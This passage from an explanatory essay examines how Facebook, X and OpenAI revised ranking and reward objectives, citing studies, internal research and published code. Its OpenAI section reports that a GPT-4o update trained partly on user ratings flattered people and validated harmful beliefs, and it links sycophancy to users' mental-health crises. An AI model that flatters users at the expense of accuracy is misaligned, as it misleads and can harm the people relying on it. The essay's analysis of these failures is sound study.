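The other clear drop came in mid-2023. By then Facebook had begun to avoid showing people several political posts in a row, and on August 1 Meta blocked news in Canada. The Canadian ban would have removed some reactions to US outlets without any change in ranking. Talaga and colleagues say they cannot attribute the drops to individual changes.

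### Which outlets lost most

The internal research and the outside study appear to contradict each other. Facebook's staff found that high-quality publishers lost more views than less trusted ones. Talaga and colleagues found that low-quality outlets lost the most reactions, 86 percent, compared with 79 percent for high-quality outlets and 65 percent for those in the middle. Their estimates of reactions per post are:

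| Quality of outlet | Apr 2020 to Feb 2021 | Late Jun 2023 to Mar 2024 | Apr to early Dec 2024 | Dec 2024 to Feb 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4,896 | 677 | 1,345 | 2,163 |
| Medium | 1,485 | 524 | 560 | 1,487 |
| High | 1,896 | 395 | 337 | 528 |

Much of the conflict comes from different definitions of "quality". The Journal's two examples of high-quality publishers are Fox News and CNN. Talaga and colleagues used a score that combines several sets of ratings to sort outlets into three roughly equal groups, with Fox News in the low-quality group and CNN in the medium one. If Fox News lost half its views, Facebook would have recorded harm to a high-quality publisher, while the outside researchers would have recorded a loss for a low-quality one.

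The lower groups in the two comparisons also differ. Facebook compared the big publishers with outlets that users considered less trustworthy, which could include obscure sites. The lower group in the outside study consists of 13 fairly well-known outlets, such as Breitbart, HuffPost and Newsmax, so obscure sites could have gained on both groups without appearing in the data.

The two sources also measured different things. Facebook counted views, while outsiders had view counts for only some posts and used reactions as a proxy. For those posts, views and reactions were closely correlated (0.79), but reactions left more than a third of the variation in views unexplained. Meta had warned in 2020 that likes and comments "don't equate to reach". A formula that no longer rewards provocation may show people an outlet's calmer posts, which would reduce the outlet's reactions more than its views.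 Low-quality outlets had drawn the most reactions per post, so measuring reactions could make their losses look worse than they were.

The difference in dates matters less for the first half of 2022, when Facebook's staff observed the effects of the blanket demotion. Reactions to low-quality outlets fell by 49 percent from the period ending in April 2022 to the next, and reactions to high-quality outlets fell by 32 percent, so the disagreement remains. But the outside result depends on the comparison's end date. From April to December 2024, reactions to low-quality outlets were 73 percent below their 2020 level, and reactions to high-quality outlets were 82 percent below theirs. The plain yearly averages for 2021 and 2024 also show a larger fall for high-quality outlets.

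Both findings can therefore be correct. Nearly every kind of news outlet lost most of its reactions because of the policy, and the evidence that unreliable outlets lost the most is fairly weak. Their extra loss is only just statistically significant in the main comparison. Facebook's finding is also less damning than it sounds if one does not consider Fox News a high-quality publisher.

### Politics returns in 2025

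On January 7, 2025, Zuckerberg announced that Meta would phase civic content back into Facebook, Instagram and Threads. "We're getting feedback that people want to see this content again", he wrote, in a post quoted by Daring Fireball (2025). Four years earlier, he had cited feedback as a reason to reduce it. People may have changed their minds, though the internal presentation suggests that most had wanted less fighting and fewer falsehoods rather than less politics. The announcement came two weeks before Donald Trump returned to office, so user feedback may not have been the only reason.

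Mosseri, by then the head of Instagram and Threads, gave a more practical reason, writing that "it's proven impractical to draw a red line" around political content, according to The Washington Times (2025). Outside data support him. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (Zaman, Couto and Garimella, 2026) examined posts from a sample of the pages and groups that 1,115 US users followed, and found that political discussion often spread into pages and groups devoted to other subjects.

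Meta's *Our Approach to Political Content* now says the company will treat political posts "more like other types of content" and may recommend them from accounts that people do not follow. This wording does not make clear whether predicted comments and shares again raise a political post's ranking score. In September 2024, users had to change a setting to see more political content, and by May 2025 they had to change it to see less. The default probably matters more than the option to change it, since Cunningham and colleagues report that few people use such controls.

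Reactions to news rose by 88 percent in the last period that Talaga and colleagues studied, from December 2024 to mid-February 2025. Medium-quality outlets gained the most proportionally. Their reactions grew 2.7-fold and returned to the 2020 level. Reactions to low-quality and high-quality outlets both grew by about 60 percent, but neither increase was statistically clear. Talaga and colleagues conclude that the end of the policy especially helped low-quality outlets, which did end up with four times as many reactions per post as high-quality ones. But low-quality outlets had begun to recover well before the reversal, in spring 2024, when their reactions doubled during the election campaign.

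Only about five weeks of these data follow the announcement, and those weeks include Trump's inauguration. Talaga and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of the new policy from the effect of the news. Later evidence is scarce, and the 2026 analysis by Zaman and colleagues covers posts only through July 2023, a year and a half before Meta reversed course.

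## Twitter and X try to rank by what users do not regret

Facebook gave survey answers more weight in ranking political posts but published no figures on how much users preferred the result. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) measured something similar on Twitter in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. They compared the company's engagement ranking with a chronological feed and with a simulated feed that ranked tweets by *stated preferences*, meaning what users say they want or value rather than what their behavior suggests.

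### What people engage with and what they want to see

In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 US adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets Twitter's ranking had picked for each person, and the researchers fetched the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants rated all the tweets in random order. For each tweet, they reported what emotions its author was expressing, what they felt themselves, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also rated how partisan the tweet was, whether its author was hostile to political opponents, and how it affected their view of each side.

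The chronological feed is a useful baseline because someone who follows angry accounts will see angry tweets under any ranking. These are the differences between the engagement ranking and that baseline, in standard deviations:

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by readers | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by readers | +0.12 |
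| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility toward political opponents | +0.24 |
| Readers' view of the other side | −0.17 |
| Readers' view of their own side | +0.08 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

If the ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 would make the average tweet in Twitter's ranking angrier than about 68 percent of tweets in the chronological feed. The effects on readers' views of each side are smaller. They are reactions to single tweets and may not last.

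The last two rows are the most relevant to what a platform should reward. Users liked Twitter's overall selection very slightly better than the chronological one, but they liked its political selection less. In Twitter's own earlier A/B tests, the engagement ranking had kept people on the site longer, yet it chose political tweets that users said they did not want.

Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed ranked by what users said they wanted to see. They took the roughly 20 tweets each person had rated and scored each one 1 if the person wanted to see tweets like it, 0 if indifferent, and −1 if not. The ten highest-scoring tweets made up the new feed, with ties broken at random. Its tweets were less angry, less partisan and less hostile than those chosen by the engagement ranking.

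But almost all of the drop in partisanship and hostility came from removing tweets by the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common as before. An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose ten of a user's tweets are political:

| Type of tweet | Available | Wanted by the user |
|---|---|---|
| Civil, from the user's side | 4 | 4 |
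| Attack on the other side | 3 | 2 |
| Civil, from the other side | 1 | 0 |
| Attack on the user's side | 2 | 0 |

Half of the available tweets are attacks, but only a third of the tweets users want are, so the feed looks calmer. The share of tweets attacking the other side barely changes, from 30 to 33 percent, while tweets from the other side disappear. People mind being attacked more than they mind attacks on their opponents, so a ranking based on their answers has the same bias and may reinforce an echo chamber. The simulated feed also did not significantly improve how readers felt about either side compared with the engagement ranking.

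This result may partly reflect the small pool of tweets. The engagement ranking had chosen about half of them, so there may have been few civil tweets from the other side to pick. Many tweets in the simulation tied because there were only three possible scores. When the researchers broke ties in favor of tweets that weren't hostile to opponents, the feed became much less hostile without showing people more of their own side.

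The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. A simulation also cannot show what people would write if the new ranking applied to everyone. Facebook's A/B tests before MSI had the same limitation. Field experiments with re-ranked feeds can at least test how readers respond.

### "Unregretted user-seconds"

On January 4, 2025, Elon Musk, who bought Twitter in 2022 and renamed it X, made a similar complaint about its feed. "Our goal is to maximize unregretted user-seconds", he wrote in a post quoted by Social Media Today, but X was pushing too much negativity, which "technically grows user time, but not unregretted user time". He promised that X would soon make a change to promote more informational and entertaining posts, and would publish it.

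Musk had been measuring user time for at least a year. In *Elon Musk's new 'user seconds' metric is another curious chapter*, Robison (2024) linked an earlier metric, "user seconds", to X's fight against bots.

X has published no formula for unregretted time. One natural way to write it is

$$U(u,i)=E[T\mid u,i]\times\bigl(1-r(u,i)\bigr)$$

where $T$ is the number of seconds that user $u$ spends on post $i$, and $r$ is the share of that time the user would later regret. Suppose a quarrel holds someone for 40 seconds, 60 percent of them regretted, and an explainer holds the same person for 25 seconds, 10 percent regretted. The quarrel earns 16 unregretted seconds and the explainer 22.5, so the explainer ranks first, although the quarrel would win on time alone.

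The difficulty is in estimating $r$. A platform can record viewing time whenever it shows a post, but it learns about regret only by asking, or by guessing from something else. There are several candidates:

- **Surveys about time.** X could ask people whether the time they just spent was worthwhile and train a model to predict the answers, as YouTube does for "valued watchtime". The wording matters. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* compares recommendations based on what people actually want with recommendations based on what they would ideally want. People were more likely to choose the first kind and enjoyed it more, but felt that their time was less well spent. A survey about enjoyment would therefore miss some regret.
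- **Complaints.** A user who taps "not interested" or blocks an author is rejecting something. But few people use such controls, and someone who spends an hour arguing may complain about nothing and regret the hour the next day.
- **Return visits.** People who regret their time may come back less often. This takes months to observe and is hard to trace to particular posts, and some people return to habits they regret.

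Surveys come closest to Musk's stated goal, but weak predictions would undo much of their benefit. One platform reported a correlation of about 0.2 between its predictions and people's real answers. At that level, a well-calibrated model's predictions stay near the average. If average regret is 35 percent, the model would on average predict about 36 percent for the quarrel and 34 percent for the explainer, instead of the true 60 and 10. The scores would then be 25.6 and 16.5, and the quarrel would rank first again. Unless X can predict regret fairly well, trying to maximize unregretted seconds will mostly maximize total time spent.

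Neither Musk's posts nor the notes X published with its code in 2026 define regret or describe a way to measure it.

### What the published code rewards

Musk promised on January 10, 2026 to publish the code for X's new ranking system within seven days and then every four weeks, PPC Land reports. The code appeared on January 20. "We know the algorithm is dumb and needs massive improvements," Musk wrote in a post quoted in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026).

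In the January notes, X described a model, based on xAI's language model Grok, that predicts how a user will engage with each post. The model learns what is relevant from each user's history of likes, replies, shares and other actions. X says it has removed every hand-made feature and most hand-written rules.

The design was the same in May, when X (2026) listed 15 actions that the model predicts:

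| Type of action | Predicted actions |
|---|---|
| Responding and sharing | like, reply, repost, quote, share |
| Looking more closely | click, visit the author's profile, watch a video, expand a photo, dwell |
| Following | follow the author |
| Rejecting | "not interested", block, mute, report |

X combines the predictions in the usual weighted sum, in which the four rejections have negative weights.

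The list includes no survey answers or later judgments about time spent. Dwell, or lingering on a post, is the closest match to "user-seconds", and the four rejections are the closest to "unregretted". A person drawn into a quarrel typically clicks, lingers and replies. The system would count all of this in the post's favor unless it also predicted a rejection. The updates X listed in May included new ways to detect spam and place advertisements, but no measure of regret.

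The rejections could still matter a great deal if their weights are large. Mick, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread on the December release, reports that the weight on "not interested" went from −43.2 in August to −55.72 in December. A like was then worth 0.708, so one expected "not interested" canceled almost 79 expected likes. The penalty was −58.8 for a mute, −31.2 for a block and −234 for a report. (Mick reads the releases with the help of Anthropic's model Claude, and this is an outsider's interpretation.)

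Suppose X predicts that 10 percent of viewers would reply to a post and 1 percent would mark it "not interested". With the August weights, including 5.0 for a reply, these two predictions add 0.50 − 0.43, or 0.07 points. With the December penalty and the same reply weight, the total falls to −0.06. So X may have made some provocative posts less profitable for their authors without measuring regret.

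However, "not interested" can also mean that a post is dull or off topic. The idea also predates Musk's announcement. Predicted negative feedback already had a high weight in the formula Twitter published in 2023, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute. The penalty is therefore weak evidence that X adopted a new objective in 2025.

Two other parts of the December code come closer to the change Musk promised. One is a rule labeled "negativity", which would cut scores by 70 percent for posts from accounts the viewer does not follow if the posts have more than 7 reposts per 100 likes or far more link clicks than usual. Mick reports that X left this rule switched off. The second rule removes the points for predicted replies from posts that X has labeled as fishing for replies. Mick thinks this rule is probably active, but the final switch is missing from the public code. The rule resembles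 Facebook's decision to stop rewarding political posts for comments, but it covers only posts that push people to reply, so it would miss a hostile post that starts an argument without asking anyone to join.

IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026) describes an October post in which Musk outlined models that would better estimate how long X users view a post and whether they read it to the end. X has not explained how much weight it will give these predictions. Finishing a long post may be a better sign of value than replying to it, but people also regret reading some of the posts they finish.

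### Outside studies of X's feed

Two studies published in 2026 used data from before January 2025, so they measured the X feed that Musk was complaining about, not the effect of the revision he promised.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, randomly assigned active US users to either the algorithmic or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks between July and September 2023. The 4,965 people who completed the experiment fall into two groups. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the experiment switched the algorithm on for some of them. The rest had been using the algorithmic feed, and some of them had it switched off. The table gives the effect of each switch in percentage points, compared with people who kept their old feed:

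| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Gave priority to issues Republicans stress | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Called investigations of Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacked a positive view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed conservative accounts | +3.7 | +0.2 |

Only the effects in the first column are statistically significant. Neither switch measurably changed party loyalty or affective polarization.

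The most likely explanation for the asymmetry is that the algorithm led people to follow new accounts, especially those of conservative activists. People who later turn the algorithm off still follow these accounts and see their posts. This may also help explain why the 2020 test of chronological feeds on Facebook found no effect on political attitudes. The two groups may also differ in other ways, because people had to choose the chronological feed deliberately. The researchers adjusted for age, education and other background characteristics, but personality could still play a part.

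If the explanation is right, a revised objective cannot immediately undo the effects of the old one. Even if X stopped rewarding hostile posts tomorrow, its users would still follow the accounts the old ranking had introduced them to.

The experiment also comes fairly close to testing Musk's distinction between time and regret. Turning on the algorithm raised a combined measure of engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and had no significant effect on well-being. But the experiment measured well-being with a general question about life satisfaction, which is too broad to detect regret over time spent on one app.

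The researchers' data also suggest that X's unused "negativity" rule would penalize many ordinary posts, including warnings and news that people pass on without liking. Posts in the algorithmic feed averaged 13,212 likes and 1,836 reposts, or about 14 reposts per 100 likes, which is twice the rule's threshold. This assumes that people's habits have not changed a lot since 2023.

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) examines personal values instead of political opinions. In September and October 2024, the researchers surveyed 715 US users about 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and security, and collected their feeds with a browser extension. They used a language model to identify the values expressed in each post, then estimated which values made a post from a followed account more likely to appear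 in the algorithmic "For You" feed.

The researchers compared each person's ranking of the values with the ranking in their feed, using a correlation that runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. Posts from accounts people followed matched their values moderately well, at 0.30. The values that the algorithm amplified correlated with users' own at −0.15. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), whose correlation was slightly positive in a replication.

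Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are responsible. People's likes and reposts correlated with their values at between 0.22 and 0.41, but their replies barely correlated with them, at −0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans. People often reply to posts they object to, and the formula Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply 27 times the weight of a like. A system that counts objections as interest will show the user more posts to object to, and the user may then reply to those as well.

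The explanation is plausible but rests on little data. The analysis of individual engagement covers only 961 actions by 149 participants. Replies were 6.8 percent of engagement, which would be about 65 replies. Epstein and colleagues say that the mechanism still needs a causal test. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), a university article about the study, states that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. The paper's results for likes and reposts suggest the opposite.

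A mismatch in values is also different from regret, since someone may be glad to have read an opponent's argument or may regret an hour spent agreeing with friends. Stanford HAI reports that the team built a browser extension that re-ranks posts by users' stated values. It also reports Epstein's warning that the extension could produce feeds that merely echo personal tastes, much like the simulated feed in the 2023 experiment.

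X has since cut the general weight on replies, and Mick reports that in December a reply between two accounts that follow each other was worth 20 points. Replies between mutual followers are presumably friendlier on average than replies to strangers, so if confrontational replies caused the mismatch, these changes should have reduced it. Repeating the 2024 measurements on current feeds would test this directly.

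## OpenAI adds user ratings to ChatGPT's reward, 2025

A company that trains a chatbot has to decide how much weight to give each kind of approval, much as Facebook and X do when they rank their feeds. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Four days later the company began to withdraw that version because it flattered people.

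### Training on several rewards at once

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a post-mortem published on May 2, describes how the company updates ChatGPT. Engineers take a model that has already learned to predict text and train it on examples of good answers. Then they use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, a *reward function* (the rule that scores an AI system's behavior during training) rates them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

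OpenAI says the score combines several signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether users like them, and whether they follow the Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave. OpenAI has not published the formula, but it may be a weighted sum, like the score of a post in a feed. If so, adding a signal reduces the relative influence of the others, even if their weights stay the same.

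Reinforcement learning changes the model that produces the responses, so a new model has already adapted to the new reward weights by the time the public sees it. A feed, by contrast, can only choose among posts that people have already written, and publishers had to work out for themselves what Facebook's new weights rewarded.

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Users are often right, so *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) counts agreement as sycophantic only when a model endorses a claim, preference or self-assessment that called for correction, qualification or resistance. OpenAI's own rules, the Model Spec, already discouraged sycophancy, stating that the assistant exists to help users, "not flatter them or agree with them all the time", as quoted by Fortune.

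### What changed in the April update

The update was to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model at the time. OpenAI typically tests many small changes separately, then combines them into one version. The changes in this update affected how the model used feedback from users, its memory of them, and fresher data, among other things. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Using these ratings was sensible because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

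OpenAI's "early assessment" in the post-mortem is that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they may have tipped the model toward sycophancy. OpenAI believes the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user ratings can favor agreeable answers. It does not identify the primary signal or say how the signals were weighted.

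OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account published a few days earlier, blamed too much focus on "short-term feedback". It said OpenAI already used ratings to shape its models, whereas the post-mortem lists them as an addition. Perhaps OpenAI had used them in some other way before making them a reward.

*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It reports that when teams examined the update, they found they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

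The best test would be to retrain the same version without the ratings and see whether the flattery disappeared. OpenAI has not published such a comparison, so the evidence for the ratings' role is the company's own diagnosis, which is plausible but hard to check.

### Two changes that are harmless separately

Soon after the launch, a user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Suppose the model writes a candid answer and a flattering one to such a question during training. All the figures in this example are invented.

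| Signal | Weight | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main reward | 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| User ratings | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Personal touch, using memory | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

The third signal stands in for any other change that happens to favor warmer answers. (OpenAI has not said that its memory change came with a reward of its own.) The totals depend on which signals the engineers include:

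| Reward | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Main reward only | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Main reward and ratings | 1.10 | 1.05 |
| Main reward and personal touch | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| All three | 1.35 | 1.40 |

Engineers who tested each addition separately would see the candid answer win both times. With both additions, the flattering answer wins, even though the main reward still scores the candid one higher and has twice the weight of either new signal. Ratings alone could also reverse the result, but only with a weight above 0.67.

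The same ratings can improve other answers. Suppose the main reward gives broken code 0.70 and working code 0.68, while users rate them 0.20 and 0.80. With the ratings added at half weight, the working code scores higher, 1.08 to 0.80. A team that looked at average results across coding, science and conversation could easily conclude that the new signal was an improvement, and for most prompts that might be true.

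### Why the checks did not stop the launch

OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of test questions, generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a launch focused mostly on harm by malicious users, so a model that was too agreeable toward well-meaning people could pass them. No test in the launch process measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk of it in GPT-4o for some time. OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

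The A/B tests were also favorable. OpenAI compares versions on users' ratings, their choices between two answers side by side, and how much they use ChatGPT. But ratings were now part of the reward, so better ratings in the test would mainly confirm that training had worked. Users in these tests at least saw what the new reward would produce, unlike users in Facebook's tests before MSI. The tests still failed because users liked the answers, and that was what the tests measured.

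Hill and Valentino-DeVries add that staff called this version HH and that, according to four employees, its users were more likely to come back daily. By then the rate at which users returned had become an important measure inside the company. OpenAI's post-mortem mentions only "usage patterns". Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025), in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, provide some support from a different source, reporting that relying on user feedback had significantly raised daily use of ChatGPT. They quote someone who worked on the model calling the gain a "'wow' bump".

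Only the least formal check, which OpenAI calls a "vibe check", picked up the problem. In this check, experienced staff talk to a new model before launch and judge how it behaves. Some of them said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in this testing and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style.

A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told the Times that the team had said HH felt off, was too eager to keep conversations going, and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. Employees' memories may have sharpened after the public failure, but the channel is a concrete detail, and it suggests that managers had more to go on than a vague feeling.

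OpenAI launched the model because users in the test liked it, a decision it now calls "the wrong call". The programmer and blogger Simon Willison thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting evaluations and A/B tests over the vibe checks.

### Rollback and promised reforms

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday, April 24, and finished it on Friday. Users complained right away. Late on Sunday night, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday, April 28, it began a full return to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

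That version, which dated from late March and which staff called GG, was itself sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had complained on X that "the last couple of" updates made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying", and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was one of them. OpenAI kept GG because it did not want to lose the version's gains in math, science and coding.

The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. HH, the April update, can explain at most some of these crises, because it was in use for less than a week and some of the conversations had begun before it. If sycophancy contributed, the versions before and after HH probably mattered more. Individual cases also cannot show how many of these people would have had a crisis anyway.

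In the post-mortem, OpenAI promised to block launches over behavior and personality problems, even when A/B tests looked good and the only evidence was testers' impressions. It also promised to evaluate models for sycophancy, offer an opt-in trial phase for some updates, and announce subtle changes publicly. The earlier post had promised to weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily and to let people choose among several default personalities.

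Most of these reforms would help OpenAI catch a bad model after training it. Critics noted that OpenAI had not committed to stop using ratings as a reward, though it could, for instance, have kept them only as a check on finished models. OpenAI could reply that ratings catch errors that other signals miss, and that the problem, by its own account, was the balance of signals. But it had not noticed the imbalance until the public did, and it did not explain how it would measure long-term satisfaction, which was supposed to correct the imbalance.

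### GPT-5 and the complaints that it was cold

OpenAI changed the reward again for GPT-5, released on August 7, 2025. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI scored the model's answers for sycophancy in conversations resembling real ones and used the score as a reward signal in training. On OpenAI's offline test, where lower is better, the most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145, the fast version of GPT-5 scored 0.052, and the slower "thinking" version scored 0.040. In early A/B tests of the fast version, sycophantic answers were 69 percent less common among free users and 75 percent less common among paying users.

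These are large improvements, and the A/B tests used real conversations. But the system card does not explain how much the grader used in the tests differed from the one used in training. If they were similar, the tests would miss any flattery that training had missed, much as YouTube could not count borderline videos that its classifier overlooked. In a related area of safety, Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford judged GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it still failed to notice harmful patterns over long conversations.

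Many users were unhappy with GPT-5. Some told the Times that it was colder and that they felt they had lost a friend. During a question-and-answer session on Reddit, others called it "dumber" and pleaded for GPT-4o, and Altman agreed to let Plus subscribers keep using the old model, according to Storyboard18's *'We hear you'*. He concluded that OpenAI needed "more per-user customization of model personality", Futurism reports. Users can now choose a "candid", "quirky" or "friendly" ChatGPT.

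Commercial pressure pushed OpenAI in the same direction. In October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5 percent by year's end. In December Altman told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". Schechner and colleagues report that those signals include one-click feedback and that Altman thinks the company has mitigated its worst effects.

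The critics of the post-mortem had therefore identified a real omission. Seven months after the rollback, OpenAI planned to rely more on the kind of data it had blamed for the flattery. The company now had sycophancy tests and a training signal that penalized flattery, neither of which had restrained HH, so the plan was less reckless than it may sound. Whether these safeguards are enough depends on how OpenAI weights the reward signals, which it does not publish.

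OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o on February 13, 2026, when 0.1 percent of ChatGPT users still used it every day. Fortune (2026) estimates that this could be about 100,000 people, some of whom complained that GPT-5.2 wasn't on the same wavelength. OpenAI has continued to adjust ChatGPT's tone, and with GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 it set out to reduce "teaser-style" phrasing, according to TechRadar's *'Its most distinguishing characteristic is its humanity' one ChatGPT user says*. Such phrasing presumably tempts people to keep chatting, which testers had also complained about with HH.

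OpenAI has also added tests for emotional reliance on the chatbot. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the new model handled emotional reliance better than its predecessor in long, deliberately difficult conversations with simulated users. The tests don't measure how common the problem is in ordinary use.

### Sycophancy in 2026

Recent measurements suggest that sycophancy is widespread and that people like it. *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026), a Korean-language overview, summarizes a study that Cheng and colleagues published in *Science* in March. When asked for personal advice, people endorsed the asker's behavior 39 percent of the time, and 11 AI models did so 49 percentage points more often on average. In about 2,000 stories from a Reddit forum where most commenters thought the writer was in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51 percent of the time.

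Cheng and colleagues also ran experiments with 2,405 people. After one conversation with a sycophantic AI, participants were more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologize, but they also trusted the AI more and were more inclined to use it again. A company that judged its models by trust and repeat use would therefore choose the sycophantic one.

Hall and Hart found a similar split in an experiment in October (described in Lee, 2026, *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*). They had 438 people discuss a relationship problem with one of three chatbots. People got more enjoyment from the chatbot that validated their views, but felt they learned more from the one that challenged them. The third, a popular model with its default settings, had about the same effects as the validating one.

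Human feedback doesn't necessarily reward flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three datasets in which people had chosen between AI answers. People preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in one dataset, 8.6 in another and only 1.5 in the third. In many of the cases where they preferred the more agreeable answer, the user was right.

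The results for individual datasets are less reassuring for a company that relies on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The difference seems to depend heavily on who gives the feedback and what they think they are judging. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, it rose to 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers, but was −2.3 points in Community Alignment, which recruited annotators in five countries to study diverse values. Arena votes are probably the closer match to ChatGPT's ratings, since both come from ordinary users of a chatbot.

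Sycophancy also has sources other than ratings. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models on three benchmarks after each stage of training. Before any training on human preferences, the models were at least 92 percent as sycophantic as they were after it. Preference training raised the sycophancy score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

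This is evidence against the common claim that sycophancy begins with human ratings, but it doesn't rule out the ratings as a cause of the problems with the April update. HH and GG were both finished versions of GPT-4o, so flattery learned in early training cannot by itself explain why HH was worse. The open models also learned from prepared sets of paired answers, which may reward different things than thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from millions of users.

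Replacing users with automated judges would not necessarily reduce flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with judges instructed to reward values such as empathy and supportiveness, chosen because they seemed likely to encourage flattery. Inappropriate agreement was 2.95 percentage points higher than when the judges played down the same values. The effect is modest, but it suggests that making a "cold" chatbot warmer could bring back some of the flattery.

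Sycophancy scores from different tests are hard to compare. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) notes that phrasing a user's message as a question instead of an assertion can substantially change measured sycophancy. Comparisons within one test are safer, and one is relevant to OpenAI's suspicion that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points across 14 models. A long stretch of impersonal text slightly reduced it, so the extra length did not cause the increase.

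## Why the revisions went wrong

The table compares the main revisions. The last column rates the evidence that the revision caused the harm or drift.

| Revision | Old fault | New objective | New harm or drift | Evidence for the link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube, 2012 | Misleading thumbnails won clicks | Expected watch time | Excessive viewing; perhaps extreme videos for a minority | Plausible for excessive viewing, weak for extremism |
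| Facebook, 2018 | Passive viewing, falling comments | MSI | Angrier posts from publishers and parties; perhaps more extreme voters | Fairly good for posts, weak for voters |
| Facebook, 2020 | Harmful posts spread through reshares | MSI with a low weight on reshares and a high one on comments | Possibly more posts written to start quarrels | Weak, an inference from the weights |
| Facebook, late 2021 | Political fighting, accusations of bias | Demotion of all sensitive topics | Big news publishers lost more views than less trusted outlets | Fairly good, from internal research, though "quality" is disputed |
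| X, 2025 | Negative posts held attention | "Unregretted user-seconds" | No measure of regret in the published code | Good for the drift, none for harm |
| ChatGPT, 2025 | Answers that users disliked | Reward with user ratings added | Flattery, and encouragement of anger and impulsive acts | Strong for the update as a whole, moderate for the ratings |

These failures do not all have the same cause. For example, ChatGPT has no publishers who rewrite their posts to suit a new formula, and X announced a goal without publishing any way to measure it.

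### A new proxy is still a proxy

Most of these revisions replaced one proxy with another or added a new one, and Goodhart's law applies to the new proxy too. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a proxy can diverge from its goal.

The simplest kind, called *regressional*, can occur without cheating or a mistake about causes. If a score equals the goal plus some error, a system that picks high scores also picks large errors. Suppose a platform has 1,000 candidate posts, of which 100 are worth 10 points to the reader and the rest are worth 5. The score is correct for 95 percent of the posts in each group but 10 points too high for the other 5 percent.

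| Type of post | Number | Value to reader | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, overrated | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Ordinary, overrated | 45 | 5 | 15 |
| Good, scored correctly | 95 | 10 | 10 |
| Ordinary, scored correctly | 855 | 5 | 5 |

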